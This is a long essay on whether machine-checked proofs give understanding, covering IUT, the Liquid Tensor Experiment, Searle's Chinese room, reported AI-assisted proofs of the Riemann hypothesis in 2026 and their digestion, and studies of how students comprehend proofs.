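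In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that it breaks down at one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists still didn't regard the conjecture as proved.

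Both sides could hope Lean would settle the matter. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (April 2026), Mochizuki described his group's attempt to formalise the theory. He considers its logic simple and already correct, so he values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. He thinks mathematicians won't study the theory until they are confident it is correct, and can't gain that confidence without studying it. A machine-checked record could break this circle by giving them that confidence first.

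His plan has five stages, and the group was still early in the first, which covers the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Completing it would show only that the corollary follows if the theorem is true. Mochizuki also says that the current code helps only readers who already understand the basic set-up, so most of the circularity remains for now. Statement fidelity would also be a problem, because few people could judge whether the Lean definitions match the theory in the papers.

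A separate effort, Project LANA, began at the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan, partly to verify Mochizuki's theory in Lean. It released an interim report in July 2026 (Project LANA, 2026). According to Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026), the team found a precise gap where Mochizuki treats two things as the same. The team knew of no argument that they are the same, and neither Mochizuki nor anyone else had supplied one.

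It is less clear whether this vindicates Scholze and Stix. Woit, who calls his opinion non-expert, thinks the gap is exactly where they said it was. A reader of the blog disagreed, quoting passages from the LANA report in which the team argues that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix described doesn't affect Mochizuki's intended strategy. The team thinks the proof depends instead on a compatibility condition that is "not manifestly false" but that they can't prove. Either way, the argument is incomplete, but the attempt to formalise it has been useful because people can now argue about whether one stated condition holds.

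A proof of the abc conjecture by another route would not show whether Mochizuki's argument can be repaired. On 8 December 2026 the news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported, in *Anthropic araştırmacısı, yapay zekayla matematiğin önemli problemlerini çözdüğünü öne sürdü*, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a series of results in number theory, including the abc conjecture. He said that he and a colleague had obtained them with extensive help from Claude. They had not yet published the proofs.

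### What Scholze learned from the Liquid Tensor Experiment

Scholze also had doubts about a proof of his own. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* recounts how he worked it out in his head during one week in July 2019, writing almost nothing down. He was hungover on the Friday but finished the proof that day because he feared he could not rebuild the argument in his head after the weekend. The theorem was part of a project with Dustin Clausen to put topology on new foundations, and Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem.

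In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check the proof, in what he called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. He explained that study groups working through the new theory had all stopped before reaching this proof. He also knew his reputation could mislead people. He had twice received full marks for wrong solutions in selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and some leading mathematicians had once approved a proof of his that contained a fatal mistake.

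Johan Commelin led the work with about a dozen other mathematicians. He divided the proof into parts and posted them on a discussion board, where people volunteered for the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta spent a week on a result called Gordan's lemma. Scholze answered questions throughout. On 29 May 2021 Lean accepted the part Scholze was most worried about. The team finished the whole theorem on 14 July 2022, as Commelin (2022) announced in *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*. The original argument had needed only minor corrections.

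Lean confirmed that the proof was correct, and Scholze said he had also learned what made it work. He had not understood this when he set the challenge, even though he had found the proof himself. In particular, he didn't know why the argument had to use a more complicated system built from whole numbers instead of the real numbers.

The theorem involves ways of measuring size that produce non-convex shapes. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, the points with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1 form a star with inward-curving sides. The star contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, because √½ + √½ is about 1.41. Gordan's lemma belongs to the geometry of convex shapes. Scholze saw how much of this geometry the team had to formalise, which led him to realise that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex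 problem about whole numbers.

Commelin also discovered that the proof didn't need advanced topology. The original version used a tool whose construction depends on it. To formalise the central part, the team listed only the properties of the tool that the proof needed. Commelin then found a simple, explicit object that has all of them.

The checking of Scholze's proof in Lean is the strongest evidence that formal checking can itself produce understanding. Scholze had found it hard to keep all the objects in the proof in mind at once, and a reader would have the same difficulty. Lean always displayed exactly what remained to be proved, so Commelin could work through the central part while seeing only a step or two ahead. Scholze described Lean as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle" of the proof. Commelin relied on a program to overcome the limits of memory, which Descartes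 had wanted to overcome by practice.

Scholze and Commelin came to understand the proof better because they knew its plan and had to keep restating parts of it, but Mehta could formalise Gordan's lemma without knowing how the rest of the argument worked. Someone who downloads the finished file and runs it learns little beyond the fact that the theorem is true. If a machine had formalised the proof overnight in 2020, Scholze would have had the assurance he wanted but might never have had a reason to think about convex geometry.

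### Can a group understand what no member understands?

Mehta and his colleagues each knew some of the proof, so perhaps together they knew all of it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell ask whether a group can know the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in this way. They distinguish between knowing that a theorem is correct, which anyone can do by trusting an expert, and knowing its proof, which requires understanding the proof's shape and key steps and knowing how to carry out most or all of those steps.

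No individual knew the proof of the classification in that demanding sense. Perhaps a dozen people had a detailed overview, and none of them had mastered all the techniques. But Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the community of group theorists did know it in 2004, meaning that its members knew it between them, not that the community had a mind of its own. NASA knows how to build a space shuttle in the same way, because one employee can write the software, another can make the fuel, and so on.

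For a group to know a proof, each contributor must understand their own part well enough to use its techniques and teach it, and some people must know how the parts fit together. A group can therefore lose this knowledge when contributors die, even if the whole written proof survives. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell acknowledge that some contributors had died by 2004, so there may have been parts that no living person understood.

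This account fits well with the idea that understanding consists of abilities. The community could repair errors in the proof, adapt its methods and explain where it used a given assumption, though no member could do these things for the whole proof. Perhaps only the members understand anything, and "the group understands" is just a convenient way of describing them. Even so, the description is useful, because someone with a question about the proof would have a good chance of getting an answer from the community.

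If 1,000 people each check 20 lines of a 20,000-line formal proof and never speak to each other, the group has checked the proof but does not understand it, because nobody in the group knows how the lines work together.

Proof assistants make collaborations of this kind easier to create. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how people can now break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct. For the classification, Gorenstein and a few others had to know how the parts fitted together. A proof assistant can confirm that the parts fit, so a project can succeed without anyone who knows this.

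### The Chinese room and the thousand checkers

The philosopher John Searle would probably have said that neither group understood anything beyond what its members understood. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to put together a reply. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

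The best-known objection to Searle, the systems reply, is that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the entire system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then be running a second mind, whose understanding he would not share. Neither side has persuaded the other.

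Searle later described a version closer to the thousand checkers. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one small unit in a neural network that answers questions in Chinese. He thought it obvious that neither the people in the gym nor the group as a whole would understand Chinese. If he is right, dividing a proof among more people cannot give the group an understanding of it that none of its members has.

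The systems reply allows that a group could understand a proof. But it is plausible in Searle's example only because the room can answer any question in Chinese, while the thousand checkers can only report whether their own lines are correct. If one assumption were dropped from the theorem, they might be able to trace which lines depend on it, but they couldn't say whether the proof could be repaired. So even someone who accepts the systems reply has no reason to think that these checkers understand the proof as a group.

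The group theorists are in a much better position than the checkers or the people in the gym. Each contributor to the classification understood a substantial part of the mathematics, whereas nobody in the gym understands any Chinese. The group theorists could also question each other, and they found and repaired many of their errors that way. Searle could accept all this and still insist that only the individual mathematicians understand anything.

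Searle and his critics agree that the person in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. An overseer who checks a few lines of a long proof, or only receives the verdict of the people who checked it, is in much the same position. If the rest of the group does understand the proof, the overseer can ask them to explain it, but until they do, the overseer has to take their word for it.

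## The AI proofs of 2026 and the work of explaining them

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and McBurnett quotes him admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The group theorists who classified the finite simple groups could answer questions about their proof because they had built it themselves, but nobody had built this proof in that way.

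That remark comes from a four-page note, which describes the discovery but does not contain the proof. The proof is 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which Williams says is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Even Alpöge, who knew the proof best, could explain only part of it. There was no paper. Fukui recounts that Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous document nobody could read.

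### Certified within a day

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For s greater than 1, zeta(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Alpöge's files also prove the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that help mathematicians count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

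Statement fidelity caused little trouble because Alpöge had proved a statement that was already in Mathlib, though getting that statement right had taken some care. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. Fukui reports that Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value, which nobody had deliberately chosen. If it had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the hypothesis as stated would have been false merely because of the assigned value. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1 anyway.

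The checks began within hours of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC that day. The independent checker nanoda accepted the proof at 19:05. Con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own correctness, accepted it at 21:19 after running for just over three minutes. An older copy of con-leche had returned no verdict because it did not support one of the types in the proof.

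By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof, and confirmed that they passed Buzzard's four tests. It ends by looking forward to the work that will explain the proof's new ideas, which nobody had needed to understand in order to certify the proof.

### The idea behind the proof

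*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide on the website of the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three stages. Following them requires knowing how the zeros of the zeta function affect the primes. Each zero contributes a wave to a certain weighted count of the primes up to y, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows roughly like y^β. If some zero had real part 0.6, the count would keep overshooting its expected value by something like y^0.6. Proving that the count never overshoots by that much would therefore rule out such a zero.

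The first stage of the proof establishes a limit of this kind. It combines several such counts and shows that, for any small ε, the combination stays below x^(1/2+9ε) over arbitrarily late stretches of numbers, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to a million. The second stage shows that no zero has real part above ½, because the wave from such a zero would exceed the limit somewhere in a late enough stretch. The third stage rules out zeros with real part below ½, apart from the negative even numbers, because all the other zeros are arranged symmetrically around the line of numbers with real part ½ and none lie to its right.

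Mathematicians understand the last two stages well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first. The idea behind that stage comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in the 1960s to prove an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. The method constructs a polynomial for which every solution is a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a zero repeated at least ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

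Mathematicians show that a zero is repeated by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude therefore needed a substitute for repetition. They used a chain of many theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge singles this out in the note as the line that would astonish other mathematicians.

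Someone who knows about Stepanov's method can see why anyone would try a long chain of lifts. This is part of understanding the proof in Hamami and Morris's sense, because it gives a reason for a choice near the top of the plan. But it doesn't explain why a chain of that length gives the limit, and proving that takes up most of the Lean code.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems in the repository *grh-lean*. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Fukui's higher figure for the compact edition, 112,827 lines, includes lines that are not code. By 26 November all six checkers that Rubinstein ran had accepted the compact edition.

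In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original was full of unneeded material by tracing individual definitions and theorems from one version to the next. In a copy of the original that volunteers had already tidied up, the main theorems depended on about 95 per cent of the material, and deleting the rest would have shortened the copy by less than 3 per cent. The version that the Lean community now maintains, which is based on Sernau's readable edition, has about 26,000 definitions and theorems, and only 47 of them clearly match one in the tidied copy. They average about 13.6 lines each, no shorter than those in the tidied copy, which has 33 times as many.

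So the theorem could be proved more briefly, even though the original proof needed nearly all of its length. Anyone who started reading the original in November would have found the text obsolete after five days. Some of its ideas may well have survived, since, as Takamatsu and colleagues point out, two passages can express the same mathematics without matching as text. The new version is also better organised. Its general library does not depend on anything specific to this proof, whereas the main divisions of the tidied copy all depended on each other. A reader can therefore hope to learn the new version one part at a time.

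How long would it take to read? Suppose that someone spends ten seconds on each line, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year:

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | about 24 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | about 104 working days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | about 26 working days |

Ten seconds a line is optimistic, because one line of Lean can call an automatic procedure whose work the reader would have to reconstruct, or cite a Mathlib theorem they have never seen. The readable edition takes four times as long to read as the compact one because it is longer, but a shorter text is not always easier to follow.

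Takamatsu and colleagues quote the repository's description of the new proof: "No mathematician has read it through". A mathematician who did so would add very little to the assurance the checkers already provide. A reader who misjudges one line in 10,000 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of judging 76,000 lines correctly.

The reader might not gain much understanding either. After 26 days they would have confirmed that every line follows from the lines it cites, as a patient person could with the computer's refutation of the chessboard puzzle. They could still be unable to say why the chain has about √X lifts, what would go wrong with a shorter one, or which parts to change to prove a similar theorem. A good number theorist would probably notice some of this along the way, but only by asking questions that checking the lines does not require. They could ask many of those questions without reading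 every line.

### What the first explanations leave out

Mathematicians use "digestion" to mean turning a correct proof into one that people can read, explain and reuse. Digestion of the Riemann proof began almost at once. Takamatsu and colleagues report that at least 89 preprints about it appeared within six days, only nine of which examined whether it was correct. On 24 November, as Fukui recounts, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, a large open collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals.

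Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the following day. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory, and it covers only the zeta function. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It leaves that inequality unproved but reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms, and identifies which facts it takes from the Lean files.

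*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. It gives a short derivation that evaluates a sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Holtz shows that these points are enough to detect any zero with real part above ½. The remaining step is an arithmetic estimate, which Holtz simplifies but does not fully prove. Holtz writes in the abstract that one of the necessary bounds is "not derived here".

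Both explanations show how the Riemann hypothesis follows from a bound on a sum over primes, which covers the two easier stages of the proof, and both leave at least part of the difficult stage to the Lean files. A reader who works through either one has first-hand justification for believing that the hypothesis is true if the bound holds, but has to trust the checkers for the bound itself. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and it is more than anybody had on 20 November, but it doesn't fully explain the stage that mathematicians had been unable to complete for 167 years.

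Other papers aim to fill the gap. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is presented as a full proof in prose and cites the readable Lean edition. Even if a written proof were complete and correct, mathematicians would still have to study it and absorb its ideas.

Prose explanations bring back the risk of undetected mistakes that Lean had removed, because no kernel checks them. If an AI system makes a mistake in explaining a theorem that Lean has verified, the theorem is still certain, but the reader would believe it for a wrong reason and might find out only when trying to use the method elsewhere. Fukui mentions one account of the compact edition that AI agents had prepared unit by unit and no human had yet refereed. Rubinstein's guide limits the risk by marking what it has not proved.

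Many mathematicians wanted to understand the proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about it in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds crowded into the main lecture theatre, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes. A week earlier Buzzard had said that "at the minute" nobody knew why the theorem was true. The guides have since made the overall plan easier to understand, but it still seems fair to say that nobody knows why the estimate at the centre of the proof is true.

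### Why people digested other AI proofs sooner

Mathematicians understood some other AI results of 2026 much faster. One is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that the real parts of the zeros of the zeta function never exceed some fixed number below 1. In the full hypothesis, that number is ½. Until 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. In October, Quanta Magazine reported that AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and that human experts had already unpacked the argument, unlike those of other recent AI proofs. One mathematician called the result's implications "staggering".

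Another is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about maps given by polynomials. For instance, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Every polynomial map has a Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, which measures how much the map stretches a small region around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original. A map that sends two different points to the same place cannot be undone, so a reader only has to calculate one determinant and substitute two points to confirm a counterexample.

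The AI model Fable produced a counterexample that refutes the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In a July essay, "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", Terence Tao wrote that people could verify it extremely quickly but would have been very unlikely to find it by brute force. Someone can do the algebra in minutes and learn that the conjecture is false, but still not know where the polynomials came from or whether there are others like them.

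Five mathematicians released a shorter version of OpenAI's unit distance proof on the day it was announced. They must have seen the proof beforehand, so they were not quite as fast as the dates suggest. Still, a small group of experts understood the argument well enough to improve it.

The most obvious difference between these cases and the Riemann proof is length, and the gap between a few polynomials and 17 million lines clearly matters. But shortening a proof only makes it possible to digest, and most of the work of understanding it remains. Sernau's rewriting removed more than 99 per cent of the lines, and the main estimate was still as mysterious as before.

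The papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 were in ordinary prose, but Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, found that they could be hard to understand and often lacked proper citations, and invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains more harshly that the company cut 372 results into 719 documents without properly crediting the ideas. Missing citations also make the papers harder to understand, because an expert who can't tell which steps are new and which are well known has to read every line as if it might be new.

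That leaves familiar ideas and the right experts, which are hard to separate. As far as anyone can tell, the Riemann proof uses concepts that mathematicians already had. But its first stage draws on theta lifts, Galois representations (which encode the symmetries of equations) and methods from Iwasawa theory, another part of number theory. Each has its specialists, but few people know all three well. A proof can therefore use only established ideas and still be partly unfamiliar to every reader. Alpöge, an accomplished number theorist, says in the note that he was out of his element with some of this material.

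These few cases can't show how much each factor matters, because the factors tend to occur together. A short argument is easier to put into prose, and experts are more willing to look at it. It is also too early to call the Riemann proof hard to digest, since Holtz's paper appeared only twelve days after the release. Still, the October papers suggest that a text that shows experts where to look helps most, and the unit distance case suggests that experts with such a text can work very quickly.

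### Whether a proof nobody understands is a proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A few days later, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go.

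De Toffoli and Duede's essay on the Riemann proof gives a reason to answer no. They argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and gain insight from it. By this standard, the 17 million lines are not a proof in the full sense. They also point out that mathematicians' proofs are usually incomplete, assume a good deal of background and often contain small mistakes. Mathematicians accept these proofs anyway, so being free of gaps can't be what makes a proof valuable to them. A formal proof has no gaps, but it may not give people the understanding that ordinary proofs do.

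This describes well what mathematicians want from proofs, but it works less well as a definition. It would mean that the same Lean files could become a proof next year because some people had studied them, which is the difficulty O'Neil faced over the abc conjecture. The computer proof about Pythagorean triples would also no longer count as a proof, although nobody doubts its result. Calling Alpöge's files a proof that nobody yet understands avoids both problems and seems to keep everything important in De Toffoli and Duede's complaint.

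The title of their essay calls the result an "empty triumph", which is harder to defend. Many earlier theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, under this assumption, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than (√x · ln x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is 10⁴⁰, the estimate is wrong by less than 4 × 10²⁰ in a total of about 10³⁸. Since November, people have been able to use Schoenfeld's result without that assumption, even if they know nothing about theta lifts.

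Cohn (2026) has an answer to this kind of example in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* ("technical debt" is a programmers' term for work that a shortcut postpones). Cohn accepts that answers can be useful but denies that people can simply ask for the ones they need, because someone who is missing a crucial piece of understanding does not know what to ask. The Riemann hypothesis is unusual because mathematicians had agreed on the question since 1859 and had already worked out many of its consequences. But to ask one of the next questions, such as what else a chain of theta lifts could prove, a person has to know roughly what the chain does.

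Fukui uses a similar phrase, "understanding debt", for the gap between knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true and having a full account of why. Fukui argues that the gap should be closed because methods pass from one problem to another only through people who understand them. That may no longer be quite right, since an AI system might apply a method to a new problem by itself. But then people would depend on the system for both results and be no closer to understanding either.

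It is not obvious who should explain these proofs, if anyone must. Huiberts thinks that whoever proves a theorem should at least explain what they did and which steps needed new ideas. Huiberts presents this as an ordinary rule of the profession, which journals have long enforced by sending back badly written papers. Alpöge still owes an explanation under this rule, and he promises one in his note. The rule is harder to apply when the author cannot yet explain the proof. Alpöge could have kept the proof to himself until he understood it, but then nobody else, including Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz, could have started working on it.

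Others would rather change what mathematicians get credit for. In his lecture "Mathematics in the age of AI" at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that mathematicians should care less about who is first to prove something and more about digestion. He especially valued the last stage, in which, as McBurnett quotes him, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians are still looking for the right proof of the four-colour theorem, fifty years after the first one.

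Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities and journals reward "motivated explanations" much as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. Sanderson argues that proving theorems used to be a good sign of understanding, because people could hardly do one without the other, but that AI has now made it possible to have a proof without the understanding. McKay's introduction to his theorem about groups seems to be the kind of explanation Sanderson has in mind, since it lets readers see how they could have thought of the proof. Credit for explanations would be harder to award fairly, because a kernel can check whether a proof is correct, but people have to judge whether an explanation is illuminating, and they can feel they have understood something when they haven't.

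The mathematician David Bessis made a more personal case in *Mathematica*, which he wrote before these proofs existed. He contrasts the official mathematics of symbols and theorems with the private work of training one's intuition until what once seemed impossible to picture becomes obvious. On that view, the Riemann proof has greatly changed official mathematics but has so far done little for anyone's intuition. This explains well why so many mathematicians found the news unsettling, but it is less helpful for deciding what an engineer or a government should want from a proof, since they may not want to train their intuition at all.

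For those who maintain Lean's libraries, digesting a proof is partly a practical matter. Other people can reuse a theorem from a formal proof only if they can find it and its statement is general enough for their purposes. Millions of interdependent lines are of little use for this, even if every one is correct. On 25 November the Lean community replaced the original proof with the rewritten one as the main version in its repository, and kept the volunteers' work on the original separately. Writing a formal proof well and putting its general results in a separate library goes some way towards making it something people can learn from.

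Alpöge was optimistic that understanding would follow, and wrote that he expected the argument to become far simpler, probably at once. The text did shrink by a factor of about 150 within five days, counting every line, but the ideas may not become clear as quickly. AI systems can shorten a formal proof quickly because Lean immediately checks whether each attempt still works, and there is no equally quick and reliable test of whether a person has understood. Mathematicians have spent more than forty years reworking the classification of finite simple groups, even with its authors there to help. But none of those authors could ask an AI system to explain any step, at any hour and in as much detail as they liked.

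Fukui accepts that an AI system may write an excellent account of the Riemann proof, but thinks the work of explaining it is finished only when people can use the ideas. Extending the argument to a new problem would be one sign that someone can. A preprint by Liu from 29 November, which *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* cites, already concerns the same hypothesis for the zeta functions of a family of number systems. In the past, an extension like this would have been strong evidence that its author understood the original proof, but now a reader would also have to ask how much of the adapting was done by the author and how much by an AI system.

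## What tests of readers show about following steps and grasping the whole

An AI system can explain any line of a proof, but a reader who has heard every line explained may still not see how the proof works. Researchers in mathematics education have studied this, mostly with students. They give some readers extra help with a proof and then ask all of them questions about it.

### Seven kinds of question

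Several of the experiments use a proof that there are infinitely many triadic primes. A number is triadic if it is three more than a multiple of 4, like 7, and monadic if it is one more, like 13, so every odd number is one or the other. The proof goes like this:

1. A product of monadic numbers is monadic, because (4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1.
2. Suppose there are only finitely many triadic primes: 3, p₂, p₃, …, pₙ.
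3. Let M = 4p₂p₃…pₙ + 3.
4. None of p₂, …, pₙ divides M, because each leaves a remainder of 3.
5. 3 does not divide M, because it does not divide 4p₂p₃…pₙ.
6. 2 does not divide M, because M is odd.
7. So every prime factor of M is monadic, and by line 1 M is monadic too.
8. But M is triadic, which is a contradiction.

*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) used this proof to illustrate a model with seven kinds of question. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) lists three kinds as local and the other four as holistic, meaning those four concern the whole proof. In the table, the questions about the main idea, transfer and examples are adapted from *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014). The others follow patterns in *Self-Explanation Training Improves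 Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014).

| Kind | Scope | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Local | What does "triadic" mean? |
| Logical status | Local | How is line 2 related to line 8? |
| Justification | Local | Why does 3 not divide M? |
| Main idea | Whole proof | Which of these two summaries is better? |
| Modules | Whole proof | Why does the proof include line 1? |
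| Transfer | Whole proof | What should M be in a similar proof about primes of the form 6j + 5? |
| Examples | Whole proof | How would the proof go if 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only triadic primes? |

The answer to the transfer question is M = 6p₂p₃…pₙ + 5, where the list of primes now begins with 5. To find it, a reader has to notice that line 3 deliberately leaves the prime 3 out of the product, because otherwise 3 would divide M. In the example, M is 4 × 7 × 11 × 19 + 3 = 5,855, which factors into 5 × 1,171, and 1,171 is a triadic prime missing from the list.

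The boundary between local and holistic questions is not sharp. Fuller and colleagues classified a question about how the proof uses line 1 as a question about justification, though it is almost the same as the table's question about modules. Mathematicians also mentioned recognising where a proof stops being routine and knowing why the obvious approach fails, two signs of comprehension that are not among the seven. In this proof, the obvious choice is M = 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 1, with p₁ = 3. No prime on the list divides this number, but it is monadic, so there is no contradiction.

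### Explaining the lines or starting with the plan

Lara Alcock designed e-Proofs for an analysis course she taught at Loughborough University. An e-Proof presents a proof on a series of screens, with boxes and arrows highlighting one part at a time. Each screen has a short, replayable recording that explains the highlighted part. Most of the explanation goes through the proof piece by piece, but some of it is about the proof's main ideas and structure.

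Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, tested an e-Proof on 49 students. They randomly assigned 21 to study the e-Proof and 28 to study the same proof on paper with no extra explanation. After 15 minutes of study, the two groups did about equally well on a test marked out of 18. When they took the test again two weeks later, the e-Proof group's average had fallen by 2.8 points and the paper group's by 1.3. The groups' scores averaged over both tests were almost identical, so the e-Proof group must have started slightly ahead and finished slightly behind. It is surprising that so much explanation brought no lasting benefit.

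To find out why, Roy and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 students reading four proofs. People's eyes tend to pause longer on each spot when a text is demanding. These pauses averaged about 300 milliseconds when students read an ordinary proof or listened to an e-Proof, but 287 milliseconds when they looked at an e-Proof with the sound off. Roy and colleagues suggest that students worked less hard on the text when they knew an explanation was available. This is plausible, though the difference is small and the students' test scores in this study did not differ.

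Another approach, which Uri Leron proposed in 1983, is to write proofs in levels, starting with the plan. His version of the triadic primes proof begins with the plan to construct a number M that has a triadic prime factor but none from the list. A passage between the levels explains how one might find the right M after two failed attempts, and the lower levels fill in the details. This gives readers much of what Hamami and Morris think is needed to understand a proof.

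Fuller and colleagues tested Leron's idea on 300 mathematics students from 50 leading American departments. Each student read either this proof or a calculus proof, in the usual order or in levels, then answered questions about it without looking back. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Calculus, usual order | Calculus, in levels | Triadic primes, usual order | Triadic primes, in levels |
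|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Transfer | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Justification | 85 | 84 | 54 | 40 |
| Example or diagram | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

Students who read the proofs in levels were somewhat better at recognising a good summary. But the proof in levels opens with a summary, so they could have remembered it without understanding much of the proof. They did no better at transferring the method to a new problem, which is harder to do from memory. Only two differences were statistically significant: the one in recognising a summary of the calculus proof, and the drop from 91 to 63 per cent on the triadic primes example. The first was only just significant and could easily be due to chance, given how many questions there were, but the second is less likely to be.

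Interviews suggest a reason for the drop. Five of six students complained that the proofs in levels jumped around, and one had drawn arrows to connect the parts. Some also found the opening summary useless until they had read the details, especially for the triadic primes, where the method was new to them. An overview seems to help most when the reader already knows the kind of argument it describes. People may therefore struggle to learn an unfamiliar AI proof from an overview alone, though these students had spent only a few minutes with a format that was new to them.

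### Readers who explain the proof to themselves

Hodds and colleagues left the proofs unchanged and trained the readers. The training takes about 20 minutes and applies to any proof. It teaches students to identify the key idea in each line and to explain the line using earlier lines or what they already know.

In their first experiment, 76 mathematics students at Loughborough either took this training or read about the history of right-angled triangles. All then studied the triadic primes proof and commented on it aloud, line by line. The trained students gave an average of 11.5 real explanations, not counting paraphrases or remarks like "this makes sense", compared with 5.8 for the others. On a test marked out of 28, the trained students averaged 18.2 and the others 14.2.

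An eye-tracking experiment with 28 students gave a similar result. The trained students scored 7.6 out of 10 and moved their eyes between lines more often than the other students, who scored 5.6. The third experiment tested 107 first-year students in ordinary lectures. The benefit was smaller, about 0.4 of a standard deviation compared with 0.95 in the first experiment, but most of it remained 20 days later, when the students were tested on a different proof.

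The experiments by Hodds and colleagues are the best evidence that careful attention to steps can help a reader understand more. However, they compared total scores, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from questions about the whole proof. They used totals because students who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others, and a statistical analysis gave no reason to divide comprehension into separate abilities. In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) reached the same conclusion about early undergraduate mathematics by having judges compare students' summaries of a proof.

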